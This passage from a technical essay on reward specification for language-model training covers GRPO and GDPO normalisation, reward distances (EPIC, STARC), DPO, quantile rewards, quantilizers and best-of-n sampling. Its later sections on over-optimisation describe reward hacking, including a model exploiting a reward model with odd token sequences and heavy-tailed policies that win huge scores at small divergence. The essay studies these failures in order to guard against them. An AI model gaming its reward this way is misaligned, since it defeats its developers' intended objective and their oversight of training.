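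The scale also changes during training, because the model's own answers serve as the reference distribution. Under variance normalisation, c gets a higher advantage than a only while c's weight is less than three times a's. As MO-GRPO makes c more common, c's weight may pass this threshold, and a then gets the higher advantage although neither reward has changed. If b disappears, the normalised rewards for a and c cancel exactly, and training stops. The plain reward sums, 1 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, would favour c throughout.

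Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA propose a similar method, GDPO. It normalises each reward within the group, adds the results with any chosen weights, and then normalises the total over the whole batch. The last step keeps the size of the updates from growing with the number of rewards. Their motivating example has two answers and two right-or-wrong rewards. If one answer earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same score whether it earns one or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the better answer twice as high a score for earning both as for earning one.

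Models were trained to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the required format. The results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters over five runs were as follows.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The zero may be due to scale. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. When all the answers to a question are equally correct, only their format rewards can differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question, which puts the format differences on the same scale as differences in correctness on other questions. Without that division, the format differences stay small by comparison.

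In a mathematics test with a length limit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 29.4% accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, compared with 23.1% when trained with GRPO. The share of overlong answers was 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate in some of Liu, Dong and colleagues' comparisons, including two of five benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, although they claim that GDPO consistently outperforms it.

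Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. One reason may be that normalisation magnifies rare failures. If only one of 16 answers is too long, its normalised length score is −3.87, and halving the weight still leaves a large penalty. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

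### Measuring the distance between rewards

Researchers who learn a reward function from data want to know how close it is to the intended one. Comparing the numbers directly would mislead them because the two functions may differ only in scale. They may also differ by potential shaping, which gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, these additions sum to the potential at the end of a path minus that at the start. Every path between the same two states gains the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal.

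EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes both differences without training a policy. It first replaces each reward function R with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the expectation is over states S and S′ and actions A from fixed distributions. Any shaping in the first term cancels against shaping in the others. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

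The choice of distribution can greatly change the distance between two reward functions. Take a one-step choice with no shaping, where the first function gives outcomes a, b and c the values 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives them 0, 1 and −2. The distance is 0.91 if the outcomes have equal weight, but 0.37 if c has a weight of 1% and a and b share the rest equally. Under either weighting, an optimal agent picks c with the first function and b with the second.

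EPIC also combines states independently, so its averages may include moves that are impossible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function can be inaccurate for such moves, because its training data didn't cover them.

*STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. If the distance between two reward functions is small, optimising one loses little as measured by the other, even in the worst case, and if the distance is large, the loss can be large. The paper proves that no distance of EPIC's type can guarantee a small loss when the distance is small. The version used in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) removes shaping, divides each function by the square root of the sum of its squared values, and takes half the distance between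 the results. This sum counts every listed transition equally, so splitting a state in two can change the distance. A distance of zero still means that the functions rank all policies the same way.

STARC needs the environment's actual transition probabilities, though not a chosen distribution of transitions. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for reaching either state, and another gives 0 for one and 2 for the other. Both have an expected reward of 1, so STARC treats them as equivalent. If the environment changes and the state worth 0 becomes 90% likely, the expected rewards are 1 and 0.2, and the two functions may favour different policies.

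## What should be specified along with an AI system's reward?

STARC treats two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. This isn't enough when training also penalises a model for departing from its earlier behaviour, because the best policy then depends on the size of the rewards. Developers often train language models with such a penalty, by maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

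where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π is the model's policy. The reference π_ref is usually the same model before this stage of training. This is the free utility of an agent that pays for information, with β as the temperature, so the best policy is again the noisy-choice formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. As in earlier examples, doubling β has the same effect on the policy as halving every reward. The table shows the effect of the reference for three responses, a, b and c, at β = 1.

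| Rewards of a, b, c | Reference probabilities | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | equal | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 90.7%, 2.5%, 6.8% |
| 4.58, 1, 2 | equal | 90.7%, 2.5%, 6.8% |

The last two rows give the same policy, although *a* has the lowest reward in one and the highest in the other. A reward function therefore doesn't determine what a model should do until the developer also states β and the reference.

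The number of training rounds should also be specified. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that N rounds at a given β, each using the previous round's optimal policy as its reference, lead to the same policy as one round at β/N. For example, five rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.02, if the reward function stays the same and each round reaches its optimum.

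### Direct preference optimisation

Rearranging the formula for the best policy, as in the derivation of free utility, gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is hard to calculate because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore skips the separate reward model. The method, DPO, puts β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the reward in the usual Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on people's choices.

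Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 1% to 4% and lowers that of another from 2% to 1%. The ratios of the new probabilities to the reference probabilities are 4 and 1/2, so the implied gap in reward is β ln 8. At β = 1 the gap is 2.08 nats, so annotators should prefer the first response 89% of the time. At β = 0.1 the gap is 0.21 nats, and they should prefer it 55% of the time.

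The identity makes precise the idea that reward is a log-probability, but only relative to a reference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written as β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term doesn't change the best policy, because it only shifts the zero point of the reward for each prompt, which is already arbitrary.

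The identity doesn't show that a model has preferences of its own. We can take any two models that give positive probability to the same responses, call one the reference, and calculate a reward function for which the other is optimal. A different reference gives a different reward function, and doubling β doubles the difference in reward between any two responses.

The annotators' choices supply a unit, the nat of log-odds, but β determines how strongly the model responds to each nat. If annotators prefer one response three times in four, the reward gap is ln 3. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by 3 at β = 1, and by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, at β = 0.1, which can turn a mild majority among annotators into a near-certainty in the model.

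### Replacing rewards with quantiles

Matrenok and colleagues remove the original unit by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over these responses, so we can now calculate it exactly:

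Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β ln Z is 0.77. Training therefore aims to make β ln(π/π_ref) for each response equal to its quantile minus 0.77, which raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers the rest. Because each response has its own target, the method, QRPO, can learn from one scored response at a time, whereas DPO needs pairs. Estimating Z from samples of the original rewards would be impractical because rare high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 would require about 10⁴⁰ samples at β = 0.1.

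On LeetCode programming problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters passed an average of 32.7% of tests after QRPO and 30.2% after DPO, up from 20.9% before training. QRPO's lead over DPO is modest, given standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, QRPO had the highest length-adjusted score for Llama with both training datasets (50.6% and 49.8%, against 47.7% and 39.4% for DPO). For a Mistral model, QRPO led by 0.4 points with one dataset and tied two other methods with the second.

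Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile in the better of the two datasets from a single reference response. Each estimate could therefore only be 1, if the training response scored at least as well as the reference, or 0 if it scored worse. This result supports comparing responses with a reference, but provides little evidence about the value of a finely graded quantile.

Quantiles also change when the reference does, so the rule about N rounds no longer applies if the developer recalculates the quantiles between rounds. After one round at β = 0.1, the best policy's median response is at the 93rd percentile of the original model's responses. A second round with new quantiles raises it to the 99.3rd percentile, while a single round at β = 0.05 would put it at only the 96.5th.

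### A lethal dose and a spelling mistake

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers to a medical question recommends a lethal dose, and that the next worst 1% contain a spelling mistake. The designer gives these answers rewards of −1,000 and −3. Their quantiles are at most 0.001 and 0.011, so they differ by no more than the 50th and 51st percentiles do. Training on these quantiles at β = 0.1 makes both kinds of answer much rarer, by almost the same factor. The number of answers with spelling mistakes for each one recommending a lethal dose rises only from 10 to 10.6.

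The loss of information matters more if the model can't predict the result of its choice. Suppose a bold style produces an excellent answer 99% of the time and a lethal one 1% of the time, while a careful style always produces a good answer. If excellent, good and lethal answers have rewards of 4, 1 and −1000, the careful style is much better, with an average reward of 1 against −6.04. But if we average quantiles instead, with excellent answers at the 99.9th percentile and good ones at the 85th, the bold style scores higher, 0.99 against 0.85.

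Matrenok and colleagues accept that quantiles may give the reward the wrong shape for some tasks, and suggest transforming them with a further function. But any function of rank alone assigns the same values to the worst 0.1% of answers to every prompt, even if those answers are lethal for one prompt and only clumsy for another. Bounded rewards have a similar problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

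Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, flatten only the top of the scale. They define a response as good if annotators would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and aim to make good responses more likely. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(u/β), so setting u to the logarithm of the chance that a response is good multiplies it by that chance to the power 1/β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the transformed reward is

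u = ln σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

and r_ref is the reward of the reference response. Subtracting r_ref also cancels each prompt's arbitrary zero. In the next table, the reference response is the good answer.

| Answer | Reward | Quantile reward | Log-sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal dose | −1,000 | 0.001 | −1,001 |
| Spelling mistake | −3 | 0.011 | −4.02 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.50 | −1.31 |
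| Good | 1 | 0.85 | −0.69 |
| Excellent | 4 | 0.999 | −0.05 |

Log-sigmoid rewards stay almost linear below the reference, so the lethal dose remains far worse than the spelling mistake, and the careful style wins. Above the reference, they level off. Suppose annotators would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on the original rewards at β = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies them by only 1.01. The smaller factor is more sensible if the reward model can't reliably tell such responses apart.

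The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance each of being helpful enough and harmless enough, while another has chances of 99% and 45%. The original rewards add up to about 4.39 for both responses. If the two judgements are independent, the transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance that a response passes both tests. That chance is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on the transformed sum to be helpful and harmless. As measured by a separate evaluator model, it improved more than a model trained on the plain sum at every level of divergence they compared.

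The designer still has to choose the reference response. Wang and colleagues recommend the 85th percentile of the model's responses as a default, but for harmlessness they used variants of "I can't answer that". The transformation also can't restore information missing from the comparisons. If annotators always prefer the good answer to both the one with the lethal dose and the one with the spelling mistake, the designer can't tell from those labels which fault is worse or by how much.

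### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Rank-based methods can limit harm that the reward overlooks. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, ranks actions by a utility function and samples from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates this with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

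A quantilizer with q = 10% never takes an action more than ten times as often as the reference does. If the reference causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000, even if its utility function ignores crashes. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/q), or 2.30 nats. Limiting a policy's KL divergence to 2.30 nats gives much weaker protection, because it limits the average log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's rather than the largest ratio. A policy within that limit could cause a crash in 32% of attempts.

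Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The model generates n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so no response becomes more than n times as likely as before. To find the divergence, let t be a response's quantile under the reference. If there are no ties, the chosen response has probability density n tⁿ⁻¹ at t. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density:

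ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln t] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

since E[ln t] is −1/n under this density. For n = 16, the result is 1.84 nats. It is an upper limit when responses can be identical, because choosing between two copies changes nothing.

Matrenok and colleagues connect best-of-n sampling to quantile rewards. If the reward is the logarithm of the quantile t, the best policy at temperature β is proportional to t^(1/β), which is exactly best-of-n with n = 1 + 1/β. Best-of-16 therefore corresponds to a temperature of 1/15.

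### How much optimisation a reward model can bear

Reward models are imperfect, so pursuing a higher score eventually makes responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score follows

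d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted constants that depend on the method and the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 6.25 nats and falls back to its starting point at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Avoiding a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid over-optimisation.

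However, the same number of nats can represent different amounts of optimisation. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A model can also change its wording in ways that affect neither score, which adds nats without adding optimisation. A limit that works for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn this may depend on the training settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says the penalty significantly reduces exploitation of reward models, but argues that it also restricts useful changes. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a penalty on large gradients replaced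 the KL penalty and gave better results, especially with weak reward models.

The right limit also depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. They prove that no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

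s √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Two nats of divergence allow a gain of at most 2s, and eight nats allow 4s. Once K exceeds the second term, more divergence doesn't raise the bound, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K with the logarithm of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would justify about 6.2 extra nats. The rule doesn't give the starting value, because nobody knows p for a real model.

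Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score rose with √(ln M) (R² = 0.992). A straight line in ln M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. Slow growth of the best gold score with the amount of data is well supported, but the exact formula is less certain. The experiments also didn't use human preferences.

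### When a small divergence permits a huge reward

The bound by Aouad and colleagues relies on normally distributed rewards, for which extreme values are very rare. A reward model's errors may instead have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, while being no more useful than the reference.

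Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. In each row of the next table, the policy exceeds a score of t just often enough to raise its average score by at least 10. The last two columns give the KL divergence for a heavy tail and a light one.

| Score t | How often the policy exceeds t | Reference exceeds t with probability 1/t² | Reference exceeds t with probability exp(−t) |
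|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, no positive limit on divergence rules out this behaviour, but a limit below 9.9 nats rules out every row when the tail is light.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and their scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for strange inputs with high scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best of these inputs in 1% of responses would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, they couldn't search every possible input, and later reward models may behave differently.

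Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality in practice. Suppose the reward model makes large errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. Selecting for extreme scores then yields mostly mediocre responses whose scores were inflated by error, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

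More recent evidence suggests that heavy tails can arise during training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned to exploit a reward model with odd token sequences. The score from an independent gold model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence.

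Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, and higher orders give more weight to responses whose probability has grown by a large factor. At order 2, the heavy-tailed policies in the table all diverge from the reference by about 4.6 nats, so a limit below that would exclude them. A heavier tail can require a higher order. At infinite order, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio of new to old probability, and a quantilizer restricts this ratio.

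*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any objective that judges an agent by outcomes instead of actions leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. If those conditions hold, a designer has to specify how far the agent may optimise as well as what it should optimise.

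### Writing down the whole objective

Like any temperature, β needs a stated unit of reward, such as a nat of annotator agreement, a quantile or a point in a game. Normalisation during training can change this unit without changing β. For each question, GRPO divides reward differences by their standard deviation but does not divide the KL penalty. Its temperature in the original units of reward is therefore β times that standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is 0.5β at a success rate of 50% and 0.3β at 90%, so the trade-off between reward and divergence varies between questions.

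Some developers instead adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, much as soft actor-critic does with entropy. This removes the effect of the unit, but the target needs a justification, and the method can still fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

The reference also needs an exact description, including which version of the model it is and whether it changes between rounds. If it changes, the limit on each round doesn't apply to the total change. Two rounds that each make a response at most 10 times as likely can together make it 100 times as likely.

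For extreme outcomes, the designer can state how much more likely any response may become. The next table compares the methods on this point.

| Method | Does multiplying rewards by 20 change the best policy? | Largest increase in a response's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with fixed β | Yes | No limit if rewards are unbounded | Depends on the rewards |
| Log-sigmoid reward, β = 1 | Yes | 1 divided by the reference's chance of a good response | Depends on the rewards |
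| Quantile reward, β = 0.1 | No | 10 times | 1.30 nats |
| Best-of-10 | No | 10 times | 1.40 nats |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | No | 10 times | 2.30 nats |

A limit on how much training can raise an answer's probability is useful only if the reference is already safe enough. If a designer can tolerate one lethal answer in a million and training may make any answer 10 times as likely, the reference must give a lethal answer at most once in ten million. To be 95% confident of this by sampling alone, the designer would have to check about 30 million answers and find no lethal ones.
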